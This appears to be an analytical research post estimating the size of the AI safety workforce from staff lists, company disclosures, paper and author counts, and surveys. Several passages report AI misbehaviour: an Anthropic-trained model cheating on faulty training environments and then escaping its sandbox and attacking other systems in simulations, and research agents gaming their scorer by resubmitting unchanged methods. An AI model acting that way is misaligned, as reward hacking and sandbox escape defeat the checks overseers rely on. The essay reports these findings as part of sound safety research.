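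Nobody has measured any of these fractions, and the academic population is so large that small changes in them greatly affect the estimate. Hilton's adapted figure is about 350 FTEs above the geometric mean of the other two inputs, a gap equal to only about 0.4% of the academic computer scientists in Leech's model. Another tenth of a percentage point would add 84 to 103 people, about as many as Todd counted in the whole field.

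Readers of *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* mainly disagreed about whether research helps much when the researchers are trying to solve some other problem. One reader thought that alignment needed focused attention and that the discount should be well above 80%. Another guessed that not having the problem in mind might make the work 10% less useful, but would not have been surprised by 98%. If $l$ is close to zero, because long-term safety is a different kind of problem, almost all of the academic contribution disappears. After the discussion, Leech concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound."

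Leech's staff numbers for safety organisations were also doubtful. He listed 40 people at MIRI, whose research page showed nine, and 41 at CHAI, which had 24 staff in total. He later said the numbers were out of date, that he had included doctoral students at CHAI, and that people connected to MIRI had told him it was larger than its website showed.

Hilton was still right to include some academics. A university researcher who works directly on preventing an AI catastrophe meets his definition even if their laboratory is not on any list of safety organisations. But much of Leech's argument concerns indirect help, which Hilton meant to exclude, and Hilton had to guess where to draw the line. The academic input covers a group that the other two inputs largely miss, but it is much less certain.

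### Whether the inputs are independent

Hilton gave the combined total a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. He says he combined the intervals by treating the distributions as approximately lognormal, which means that an estimate is as likely to be twice the true value as half of it. As with the rows of McAleese's table, the correct width also depends on whether the errors are independent.

Let $\sigma_1$, $\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_3$ be the standard deviations of the inputs on a logarithmic scale. The standard deviation of their geometric mean is

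$$\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \sigma_3^2}}{3}$$

if the errors are independent, and

$$\frac{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \sigma_3}{3}$$

if they move together perfectly. For technical work, Hilton's intervals imply values of 0.59, 0.82 and 0.49. Around a central estimate of 312, independence gives an interval of about 170 to 580, and perfect dependence gives about 110 to 890. Doing the same for governance and adding the ends together gives about 230 to 760 for the whole field in the first case and 150 to 1,150 in the second.

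The errors in Hilton's three inputs are not independent. Leech's post uses AI Watch as a source, Leech and McAleese both used the Alignment Forum to find researchers, and all three inputs cover many of the same organisations. Hilton adjusted each input to fit his own definition, so any mistake in applying it probably affects all three. He hoped that mistakes would roughly cancel, as they often do in a calculation made of many rough guesses, but mistakes the inputs share are less likely to cancel.

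His published interval is wider than it would be if the three estimates were independent, so it doesn't overstate precision by much. The true interval is probably closer to 150–1,150 than to 230–760. The number of estimates is more misleading than the interval, because three estimates sound like independent evidence, but these were partly based on one another.

### From 300 to 400 to a few thousand

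Earlier in 2022, 80,000 Hours had published an estimate of 300 people, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,500 and about two thirds of them in technical research. That estimate also used AI Watch and took Hilton three or four hours, while the estimate of 400 that replaced it on 19 December 2022 took about two days. The change raised the implied number of technical researchers from about 200 to about 300, so anyone comparing the two versions could have concluded that technical research had grown by half in less than a year.

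Hilton wrote in a footnote that the change was a "(hopefully!) improved estimate, rather than a notable change in the number of researchers." He also doubted that the difference between 300 and 400 mattered for decisions, since the field was highly neglected either way. Moving from 300 to 400 lowers the neglectedness score by 0.25 points on the scale 80,000 Hours uses to compare problems.

The figures are easy to confuse because the same round numbers refer to different groups. The 300 on Hilton's 80,000 Hours page covered everyone working on the problem, while McAleese's 300, from the same year, covered only technical researchers. Both then gave a total of about 400, but Hilton had used McAleese's table as one of his inputs, so the two totals are not independent.

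In March 2024 Vaipan asked on the EA Forum what had happened to the figure of "only 400 people", misdating it to 2020. The 80,000 Hours estimate was then about 15 months old. McAleese suggested updating his own total of 400 with his growth rate of 28% a year, which gives about 580 after a year and a half. That rate came from technical organisations alone, so applying it to governance staff was a further guess. He also suspected that the number of academics had grown faster and that the true total could be much higher.

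80,000 Hours currently estimates that a few thousand people work on a broad set of problems, including loss of control of AI systems and the use of AI to seize power, design biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Hilton's estimate of 400 covered only direct work on existential risk, with explicit exclusions, so the increase reflects both growth in the field and a broader definition of it.

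Todd has given a rough figure for the number of people working on misalignment alone. A reader remembered 80,000 Hours saying 200 people in about 2021, and Todd replied that he was "pretty confident it's thousands rather than tens of thousands". He based this on his knowledge of the organisations. 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predictions, but had not published them.

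If "thousands" means at least 2,000, Todd's figure is more than three times the 604 technical FTEs on McAleese's 2025 list, and nearly twice McAleese's technical and non-technical totals combined. Todd doesn't define whom he counts, but he may be including part-time researchers, academics and company staff whom McAleese leaves out. In October 2025, McAleese told a reader of Hilton's post who had asked how many people ought to be working on the problem that a few thousand FTEs seemed minimally sufficient, judging by similar problems in the past. The field was well short of that by McAleese's own count, but might already have reached it by Todd's.

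## Counts of safety staff inside AI companies

Todd's "thousands" and McAleese's 604 are easier to reconcile if many of the people missing from McAleese's count work at AI companies. His 2025 list has 85 technical safety staff at three of them: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Such companies are among the field's largest employers, but their safety staff are the hardest to count because the companies rarely publish the size of their safety teams, often reorganise them, and have many staff who combine safety work with product work.

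### What the companies disclose

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on their safety practices and sends them a survey. In the survey, the institute asks each company to name the teams that focus mainly on technical safety research, separating immediate product safety from longer-term work. It also asks for the number of technical FTEs, with each person counted once under their main team. The table shows the replies in the July 2025, December 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the institute's *AI Safety Index*.

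| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 4 | no figure | no figure |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI | confidential | 20–30 | 10+ |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta | no figure | no figure | no figure |

The few numbers are hard to compare. Z.ai's first figure covered its evaluation, safety and post-training teams, while its second, seven months later, covered only a "Safety Center" that works on jailbreak prevention and similar safeguards. The second figure is at most half the first, but Z.ai may not have lost any staff. Three of xAI's four people divided their time between fundamental research and product safeguards, and the fourth worked only on product safety. A year later the index reported "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, which had not answered that year's survey.

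OpenAI named its teams without giving their sizes. It listed seven subteams and projects in December 2025 and eight in July 2026, when it added Preparedness, which deals with catastrophic risks. OpenAI had first set up a Preparedness team in 2023, but in April 2025 Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that the team's head had left the role and that several other teams now shared the team's work. Anyone tracking OpenAI by team name would have recorded that a team closed and a new one opened, even if the same people had done the same work throughout.

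Departures don't give a reliable trend either. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, in May 2024. John Schulman, who led OpenAI's alignment work, left that August, and its safety lead, Lilian Weng, left in November. The July 2025 index advised OpenAI to rebuild the safety capacity it had lost. In February 2026, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI and Mrinank Sharma, the head of safeguards research, resigned from Anthropic. That autumn, thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers and that David Robinson, who led the writing of its safety reports, had resigned. These people are mostly senior or outspoken, and ordinary hires don't make the news, so a team could lose several well-known members and still grow.

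Some people who leave stay in the field. Schulman went to Anthropic, as did Andrea Vallone in January 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports that she spent her last year at OpenAI leading research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental illness. Under a broad definition of safety, she moves from OpenAI's row to Anthropic's. If the definition covers only alignment, the field gains a researcher, because her earlier work did not count.

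### Olson's count of 373

*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column by Parmy Olson from March 2026, gives an outside estimate of 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. The companies had declined to give Olson staff numbers, so the estimate comes from Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources.

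That makes the share at most 3.4%. Glass.ai deliberately counted generously, including people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Bug bounty participants are usually outsiders, so some of the 373 may not be among the 11,000. It is also odd to describe these participants as working full time. On the other hand, Olson accepts that a search of public data probably misses some relevant staff.

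OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low but declined to provide better ones. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" how many people there work on reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety work is spread across its main teams. The companies would prefer a larger number, but the objection is plausible because the estimates could miss people who have technical job titles and spend half the week on safety.

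Olson takes the low share of safety staff as evidence that the companies care less about safety than they claim, but staffing is only one measure of how much they care. OpenAI, for example, promised the Superalignment team 20% of its computing power, and a headcount would not show whether it kept that promise. Olson's complaint about secrecy is stronger, since the companies could settle the argument by publishing the numbers.

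### Why 373 is so much larger than 85

The column gives a separate figure only for Anthropic, whose 119 safety staff are about three times the 40 on McAleese's list. The other three companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, had 254 in total. McAleese's list has 45 for OpenAI and Google DeepMind and doesn't include xAI. If xAI still had about four safety staff, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together had about 250, more than five times McAleese's figure.

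The two counts are six months apart, and growth explains little of the difference. Anthropic's count had grown by 39% a year since 2022 and would reach 47 after another six months at that rate. If Google DeepMind had 40 people in 2025, as a reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* suggested, xAI had four, and all four companies grew at Anthropic's rate, their total six months later would be about 117. A broader definition or staff whom McAleese missed would then have to explain the remaining 256 of the 288 extra people, or roughly nine tenths of the gap.

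Different definitions probably explain most of the difference between the counts. At companies, McAleese counted only full-time technical teams, whereas Glass.ai looked for people who align AI tools with human values, keep them secure, or prevent them from sending users into psychosis. The table compares these two rules with the Future of Life Institute's question. Several entries are inferences because neither McAleese nor Olson published a full list of eligible roles.

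| Work | 2025 staff list | Institute's survey | Glass.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | yes | yes | yes |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) and tests for dangerous capabilities | probably | yes | probably |
| Trust and safety, such as filters against misuse | probably not | yes, described separately | yes |
| Security | probably not | not mentioned, though Meta listed a security team | yes |

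Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* also defines the work broadly, with sections on security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Only the alignment section closely matches what McAleese was trying to count. A company that defines safety this broadly will find 119 too low, though a forum author counting only people who study misalignment might find it too high.

The column doesn't divide the 373 by role, so nobody can calculate exactly how much of the gap comes from differing definitions. McAleese's figure of 15 for OpenAI is surely too low, though, because it would mean about two people for each of the seven subteams and projects that OpenAI named three months later, all in areas such as interpretability and alignment evaluations. Replacing his three company rows with Olson's 373 would raise his total from 604 to 892 but would also add many people he meant to exclude.

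Some of the work that matters most for alignment, such as fixing faulty reinforcement learning environments, may appear in neither count. These environments are the simulated tasks on which a model practises, and a faulty one lets the model earn rewards by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes a disproportionate share of misaligned behaviour to faulty environments. After Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of them, the model behaved worse than before, breaking out of its sandbox and attacking other systems in simulations.

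In April 2026 Anthropic paused changes to its production environments for about a month and asked the staff who owned them to test and repair them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments. These staff normally work on making models more capable, so a count of safety staff would probably leave them out. Based on Anthropic's account of what causes misalignment, they may have done as much for alignment that month as some full-time safety researchers.

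### The 150 engineers Anthropic reassigned

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, as part of a company-wide effort. Some researchers temporarily moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

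McAleese's method and the Future of Life Institute's question would both exclude the 150 engineers, because the engineers left their main teams only temporarily. Glass.ai's definition covers security, but its sources would probably miss the move, because few people update their LinkedIn profiles for a three-month job. An internal headcount using the same broad definition could have added all 150 to the 119 in May, for a total of 269, and then lost most of them by July.

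The effect on an FTE count would be smaller. If all 150 worked on the effort for three months, that is

$$150 \times \tfrac{3}{12} = 37.5$$

person-years, close to the 40 in McAleese's row for Anthropic. Hilton's definition, direct work on existential risk, would cut this further. Stopping thieves from stealing a dangerous model plausibly qualifies, but keeping a product online doesn't, and Anthropic does not say how many engineers did each.

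The dates are also easy to get wrong. Anthropic described the reassignment on 31 August, after most of the teams had met the criteria to go back. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* then reported that the company "is seconding" 150 engineers. Anyone relying on that article for a count would include the engineers in the autumn total and might treat them as a permanent increase.

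### Research by automated researchers

Even a perfect headcount would now be a poorer measure of how much research gets done, because AI agents have begun to do some of it. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents had outperformed human researchers on one open problem, which was to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. They argued that a shortage of researchers was holding alignment back, because there were far more promising directions than people to pursue them.

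Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried a broader range of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. They gave each one to a group of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. An agent searches the literature, proposes a training method, writes it up as a short paper and submits its code to an automated monitor for approval. It then trains a small language model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scores the result, and the agent keeps trying for up to 48 hours. The agents share their findings and can build on each other's code.

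The score depends on three to five safety benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues measure how much of the distance to a perfect score the method closes:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that improves two benchmarks and leaves a third unchanged gets zero. A method also fails if it clearly damages the model's general ability. For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 agent runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

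To compare the agents with human researchers, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety research (2.5 years on average). Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could use AI assistants to search for papers and write it up, but the concept had to be their own. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the best agent method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

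The comparison heavily favours the agents. They could see their scores and revise their methods, while the humans had one attempt. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, compared with about four human ideas per failure. Taking the highest of so many noisy scores biases the result upwards. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging general ability, but the scoring rule puts first attempts at a disadvantage, because an idea that needed one adjustment to work on the last benchmark would look as bad as a useless one. Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct comparison, and treat it as evidence for a division of labour in which humans choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and humans refine them.

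In another test, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. All the runs began with the same survey of earlier literature, so this doesn't show that human ideas are worthless.

The costs matter more for headcounts than who won. An agent costs about \$4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid \$150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours costs \$960, excluding graphics processors and the literature review, while one researcher's eight hours cost \$1,200. If agents worked on all ten failures at once, there would be 50 of them, more than the number of people McAleese counted at Anthropic. They shouldn't be counted as 50 researchers, but a small team that uses them can test far more methods than one would expect from its headcount.

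Anthropic calls the results "early positive signals". It warns that the tests are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that it hasn't checked whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The method also depends on having a benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important alignment tasks are "fuzzy" and hard to supervise, so automated research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither humans nor other agents notice, even if the agents weren't trying to deceive anyone.

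Agents therefore affect the headcount unevenly. They are most useful for work like training chatbots to behave well, which employed about 1,000 people according to a guess in the 2023 list. They may add much less in agent foundations, where there is no benchmark to improve on and a person still has to judge whether an argument is right. Multiplying the whole workforce by one factor for AI assistance would hide that difference, and nobody has yet published estimates of the factor for each kind of work.

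## Counts of authors and papers

Publication records can include people whom staff lists and company counts leave out, such as academics who call their safety research something else and company engineers who spend a month a year on it. To estimate the size of the field from papers, a researcher chooses which conferences or journals to search, decides which papers concern safety, works out which names belong to the same person, and sets how many papers someone needs to count as a member of the field.

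Each step of a count can introduce errors. Searching only conferences leaves out work that appears in company reports, preprints or forum posts. Deciding which papers concern safety requires a definition and thousands of judgements, usually based on the abstract alone. Counting by name can count one person twice under different spellings, or merge two people who share a name. A threshold of one paper includes someone who helped with an experiment five years ago, while a higher threshold excludes doctoral students who have just started. Author counts also don't measure FTEs, since one author may spend a year on a paper and another an afternoon.

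Matching authors' names is probably the smallest problem in these counts, but the definition of safety and the threshold matter far more. When Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) cleaned and matched the names of computer science authors on the preprint site arXiv for *Behind the Paper Explosion*, their count for 2025 fell by only 1.4%.

### Deciding which papers count

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, searched 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences: four on machine learning, three on language processing and three on AI ethics. Silva mainly wanted to know whether safety research addresses harm to Black communities, so the estimate of the field's size was a by-product.

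A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract as safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. Safety meant research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. The model was instructed to classify unclear cases as safety or ethics. Another version of the model, given longer instructions, then scored how central safety was to each of the 3,172 safety candidates. Silva dropped the papers in which safety was a minor topic, which left 2,182.

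To check these labels, Silva ran a model from a different family on samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged in either safety or ethics. They agreed 85% of the time on whether that concern was central enough, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only a moderate 0.46. One person then labelled the disagreements. In the first step, this person sided with the original model in 12 of 30 cases; in the other 18, the model had wrongly kept a paper. In the second step, the person sided with the original model in 29 of 34 cases. This is decent validation for an inexpensive method, though it cannot catch papers that both models mislabel in the same way.

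The choice of definition makes a bigger difference than these errors. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences. Their data also run from 2020 to 2025, but without the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether safety or ethics was the main topic. In a test on papers with known labels, the keywords caught 91% of the safety papers but had a false positive rate of 41%. The language model could remove the false positives, but it never saw the papers that the keywords had missed. Two annotators checked 120 of its decisions and agreed with 109 and 113 of them. (Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 between the annotators,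 but that is 111 divided by 120, the plain rate of agreement.)

This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. Other counts use different definitions of both safety and the surrounding literature. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for safety and reliability papers within research on generative AI. ETO's *ai safety*, a table of English-language articles by country, lists 11,829 articles with an American author for 2019 to 2024. It gives this as 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide.

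| Count | Papers searched | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva | 69,290 at ten conferences | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 at twelve conferences | 2,874, or 3,483 with mixed papers | 2.8% or 3.4% |
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 on generative AI | 1,178 | 12.5% |
| ETO | AI research with English titles and abstracts | about 56,000 | about 2% |

The top two rows are largely counts of different papers, even though they appear to agree. Silva matched the two datasets and found that the DeepSeek screen had classified only 27% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers as safety, with 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and 10% under ethics. Roytburg and Miller include work on robustness, uncertainty and formal verification, and some of the papers they accept use "safety" in a different sense, such as those on reinforcement learning that avoids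 risky actions.

An older approach selects research by its motive. Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* collects research that was motivated by the safety of "transformative" AI and gave readers substantive information about it. McAleese's own definition, work done to reduce existential risk, is close to this. Such a definition is hard to apply to 69,290 papers because authors seldom state that motive in an abstract.

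### From 34 papers to 1,282

Silva confirmed 34 safety papers for 2020, which was 0.5% of all accepted papers, and 1,282 for 2025, which was 6.4%. The annual growth rate is

$$\left(\frac{1282}{34}\right)^{1/5} - 1 \approx 107\%.$$

The number of papers therefore slightly more than doubled each year, while the staff lists imply growth of 21–30%.

Most of the increase came after 2023. There were 160 safety papers in 2023 and 580 in 2024, and growth was about 68% a year up to 2023 and about 183% a year after it. The 30% figure for staff growth covers 2022 to 2025. Subtracting the other years from Silva's total leaves 126 papers for 2021 and 2022 together, so if the count rose every year, 2022 had between 63 and 92. Papers then grew by roughly 140–170% a year from 2022 to 2025, so the gap between paper growth and staff growth is wider when both cover the same years.

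The conferences also grew, from 6,946 accepted papers to 20,160, or 24% a year. If safety papers had stayed at 0.5% of the total, their number would have grown about as fast as the staff lists. The rest of their growth came from the increase in that share, which rose by 67% a year.

The 107% annual growth rate is doubtful for two reasons. First, the 2020 count is so small that if the classifier missed ten safety papers that year, the rate falls to 96%. The second and more serious reason is the step that removes papers in which safety is a side note. Silva argues that the growth is not an artefact of the initial screen, because the confirmed share stays about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the screened share in every year. But a constant gap removes a larger fraction of the screened papers when the screened share is small. The second step removed about three quarters of them in 2020, cutting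 the share from about 2% of all papers to 0.5%, but only about a fifth in 2025, when it cut the share from about 8% to 6.4%. Without this step, the number of safety papers grew by about 60% a year.

Silva's explanation is that safety papers became more committed to safety as the field grew. This may well be true, but it means that nearly half of the growth rate depends on the label the two models agreed on least.

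The class boundaries probably add to the growth too. Under Silva's rules, a paper on fooling an image classifier belongs to reliability, while a paper on fooling a large language model belongs to safety. Someone who worked on image classifiers in 2020 and language models in 2025 would look like a new safety researcher, even if their methods and interests had barely changed. Red-teaming and adversarial robustness make up a quarter of confirmed safety papers. The rule is sensible, since language models are the more capable systems, but under it the general move to studying language models counts as growth in safety research.

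A broader definition gives slower growth. ETO found that AI safety research grew 312% between 2018 and 2023, or 33% a year, which is close to the staff figures. ETO's period ends before the jump of 2024, but Silva's confirmed papers were already growing at twice that rate by 2023, so the choice of years cannot fully explain the slower growth. ETO also found that from 2019 to 2024, the number of articles with an American author rose by 66% (about 11% a year) and the number with a Chinese author by 365% (about 36% a year). A staff list with only one clearly Chinese row would miss most of the faster growth.

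### From papers to people

Roytburg and Miller counted 20,690 authors in their study of who writes papers with whom. To keep their coauthorship network from becoming too sparse, they removed everyone with only one paper in the dataset, which left 4,564 people, or 22%.

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 | 20,690 |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 | 4,564 |
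| Share remaining | 13% | 14% | 61% | 22% |

The total of 4,564 includes people who work only on ethics, so it should not be quoted as a number of safety researchers. The safety-only figure is 1,233, about twice the 604 people on McAleese's 2025 list, but it is probably too low for this threshold. An author counts as safety-only if none of their papers matched an ethics keyword, and those keywords include "transparency", "misinformation" and "human-in-the-loop". People who publish more are more likely to use one of these words, which is why so many of the authors with several papers are mixed. Adding all the mixed authors gives 3,561, though some of them must work mainly on ethics.

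The threshold also excludes newcomers. If the number of papers doubles every year, about half the papers in a dataset come from its final year, and people who started then have had little time to publish again. The missing NeurIPS and ICML papers make this worse. But the count covers six years, so it includes people who published twice in 2020 and then left, and it does not measure how many people worked in the field at any one time.

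A regularity called Lotka's law describes how many authors a threshold will remove. It gives the number of authors $Y$ who have published $X$ times as

$$Y = \frac{C}{X^n},$$

where $C$ is the number who have published exactly once and $n$ is usually about 2. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* fits the law to six months of posts on the Alignment Forum in 2022 and gets an exponent of 2.3. With that exponent, 70% of authors post only once. The conference data fit an exponent of about 2.7, because 78% of the authors there have only one paper. The difference between "has published" and "has published twice" is therefore a factor of three to five in the size of the field.

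The Forum figure is ambiguous. McAleese writes that about 80 people posted in those six months, but he also uses 80 as the value of $C$, which counts only people with a single post. If 80 people posted once, the law gives about 115 authors in total. If 80 is the total, only about 56 of them posted once. The larger total fits better with the "Other" row of his staff table, which also has 80 people but leaves out Forum authors who worked at the organisations he had listed.

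McAleese then used the law to calculate that doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of posts, and he expected papers to increase at the same rate as researchers. This follows automatically from holding $n$ fixed, so it isn't really a finding. At the conferences, the number of papers has grown much faster than the number of researchers on his lists.

### Why papers grew faster than staff

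Li and colleagues start from an identity that holds for any set of papers:

$$P = A \times Q.$$

The number of papers in a year is $P = A \times Q$, where $A$ is the number of people who published at least one and $Q$ is the average number of papers per author. This holds under any rule that gives each paper one unit of credit in total. One such rule divides the credit equally, so each author of a four-person paper gets a quarter. Another gives it all to the first author, in which case $A$ counts only first authors. Growth factors multiply in the same way, so if papers grow by 107% a year and authors by 30%, output per author must grow by $2.07/1.30 - 1$, or 59% a year.

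The table shows how fast the output of the people on the staff lists would have had to grow from 2020 to 2025 if they wrote all the safety papers, or a constant share of them.

| Safety papers | Growth of papers | Required if staff grew 21% a year | Required if staff grew 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 107% a year | 71% a year, 15-fold in total | 59% a year, 10-fold in total |
| Screened, roughly | 60% a year | 32% a year, 4-fold in total | 23% a year, 3-fold in total |

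This did not happen in computer science as a whole. Li and colleagues attribute 98.9% of the growth in computer science papers on arXiv from 2022 to 2025 to an increase in the number of authors and 1.1% to higher output per author. Crediting each paper only to its first author changes the split to 91.1% and 8.9%. ICLR, another large machine learning conference, received 24 times as many submissions in 2025 as in 2017, from 25 times as many authors.

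People who published in both 2021 and 2025 raised their output by 41%, but the average stayed flat because newcomers publish less. Even the 41% gain is only 9% a year, well below the smallest figure in the table. It is hard to believe that safety researchers' output grew several times as fast as that of other computer scientists, though AI tools might have helped them more.

So the identity does not reconcile the two growth rates. It suggests that the number of people writing safety papers grew nearly as fast as the number of papers, and that most of these people do not work at the organisations on the staff lists. The size of the literature also suggests this. Computer science papers on arXiv have averaged 4.75 authors in recent years. If safety papers are similar, the 1,282 papers of 2025 have about 6,100 author credits. The 604 people on McAleese's list would need about ten papers each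 to account for them, while the average computer science author appears on 2.4 papers a year.

Some of the growth may come from safety staff who posted on the Alignment Forum in 2020 and now submit the same kind of work to conferences. Such changes can have a large effect. From 2010 to 2023, the number of computer science papers grew 12-fold on arXiv but only doubled in DBLP, a database of formal publications, partly because more established authors began to post preprints. But if staff on the lists can account for only a fraction of the authorships, their move to conferences cannot explain most of the increase.

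That leaves machine learning researchers who moved into safety, and researchers whose work changed little but came to be labelled as safety. The topics that grew suggest that both groups are large. In Silva's data, papers on attacking, defending, constraining and testing models, topics close to ordinary machine learning, rose from about six in 2020 to about 770 in 2025. Papers on agent foundations, which few people study outside the dedicated safety community, rose from about six to about eight over the same period.

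Conversely, some large employers on the staff lists hardly appear in the conference data. METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, which specialise in evaluations, account for 100 of McAleese's 604 people. Silva found only 28 papers in six years whose main topic was dangerous-capability evaluations, scheming and deception, control, or biological risk. Evaluators often publish reports instead of conference papers, and Silva's corpus excludes reports.

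Telling new entrants from relabelled work would require following individual authors. Li and colleagues did this for arXiv and found that about three quarters of the people who posted their first computer science paper there between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. The same check on first-time safety authors would show what they worked on before. Earlier papers about fooling image classifiers would mean that much of the growth is relabelling, whereas papers about translation or robotics would mean that people have changed fields.

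McAleese found 45 researchers with the tag "AI governance" on Google Scholar in 2022, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* reports over 300. That is growth of at least 88% a year, compared with about 30% a year for non-technical staff in the same post. People choose their own tags, so some of the growth may come from researchers adding the tag to existing profiles. Only about eight of the 45 worked outside the organisations McAleese had already listed, so the tag added few people to his 2022 count. The tag count doesn't cover technical research, and it may include people whose work on AI governance has little to do with catastrophic risk.

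The averages from Li and colleagues also allow a rough guess at how much labour the safety papers took. With credit for each paper divided among its coauthors, the average computer science author on arXiv produced about half a paper in 2025, and the average author who had also published there in 2021 produced about one. At those rates, 1,282 papers would take between 1,300 and 2,600 people a year to produce, which is two to four times McAleese's total. The guess could be too high, because many authors also teach, take classes or write software, and so spend only part of their working year on papers. It could also be too low, because a paper accepted by a leading conference probably takes more work than an average preprint, and because Silva's ten conferences publish only part of the research.

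## Surveys of the community and records of training programmes

Surveys can reach researchers who never publish, and training programmes have records of everyone they admit. Estimating the size of the field from either source requires an assumption about the people it leaves out.

### From respondents to a population

If 120 people answer a survey for alignment researchers, at least 120 people describe themselves that way. Nobody knows what share of alignment researchers such a survey reaches, and its coverage is probably uneven, because respondents choose themselves and the most committed are more likely to see the link and follow it. People also use the label loosely. *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, a set of forum polls, first put its questions to a panel of 15 "alignment researchers" that included the blogger Scott Alexander, who would probably not appear on a staff list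 of technical researchers.

A subgroup of known size can help estimate the size of the whole community from a survey. Suppose a hypothetical laboratory employs 40 alignment researchers and ten of them answered the survey. If the survey also reached a quarter of everyone else, its 120 respondents represent 480 people. This estimate depends heavily on how many people at the laboratory responded. It would be 686 with seven respondents and 369 with 13.

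Two overlapping lists work in the same way. If one has $n_1$ names, the other has $n_2$, and $m$ names are on both, the estimated population is

$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If 36 of the 120 respondents are also among the 150 people at a conference, the formula gives an estimate of 500. It assumes that people on one list are no more likely than anyone else to be on the other, which is often false. Suppose the field has 1,000 people, but only 400 of them read the forums where the organisers advertised the survey. All 120 respondents and 120 of the people at the conference come from those 400. The overlap expected by chance would be $120 \times 120 / 400 = 36$, so the formula would again give 500, half the true number.

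Nobody seems to have published an estimate of either kind for AI safety, and data on training programmes suggest that making one would be difficult. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* describes 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships. GovAI (118 profiles) and ERA (84) have 13 people in common, which implies that about 760 people attend such programmes. MATS (218) and ERA have only six in common, which implies about 3,050. The estimates probably differ fourfold because people tend to stay on either the technical or the governance side of the field.

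### Effective altruists working on AI

The method has worked better for effective altruists. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* had 926 respondents who rated their engagement at 4 or 5 out of 5. To find out what share of such people had answered, the researchers looked at several groups whose size they roughly knew:

| Group | Took the survey | Size of group | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in a shared chat workspace | 11 | 28 who answered a poll | 39% |
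| EA Forum members | 613 | 1,522 active accounts | 40% |
| Local group members | 907 | 2,124 regular attendees | 43% |

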